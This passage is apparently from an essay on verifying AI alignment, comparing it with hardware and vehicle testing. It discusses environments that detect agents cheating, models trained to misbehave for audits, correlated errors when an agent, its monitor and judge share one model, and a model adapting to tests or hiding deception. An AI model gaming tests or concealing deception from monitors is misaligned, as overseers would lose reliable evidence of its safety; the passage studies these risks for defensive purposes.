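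In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games so that software could detect when an agent used them, without a judging model. These experiments test whether an agent will cheat. A model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, is a closer counterpart of a mutant. A team could measure how many such models its audit detects. But planted misbehavior may be easier to find than misbehavior that develops during ordinary training, much as fuzzers reached the planted software bugs more easily than real ones.

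Errors shared by the agent and its checks would also be harder to notice in alignment research than in hardware. A hardware team can reduce the risk of shared errors by having someone write the reference model without seeing the RTL, and Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (2026) lists independent verification among its requirements for AI. In automated alignment research, the agent, the monitor and the judge may all be versions of one model. Bowkis and colleagues warn that errors could then be correlated across the three, and that training for human approval would leave mainly the errors that reviewers tend to miss.

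Suppose ten studies find a model safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. Suppose instead that all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong whenever it is false. The chance that all ten are wrong is then 10%, and more studies that share the assumption would not reduce it.

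These differences make a falling failure rate harder to interpret. When a vehicle team stops finding new bugs despite a serious effort, Hollander says the remaining risk may be acceptable or the tests may be stuck. With a highly capable AI, the model may also have adapted to the tests. He suggests testing saved versions from earlier in training with new scenarios and checks. He argues that deception probably develops gradually, so an earlier version may hide it less well.
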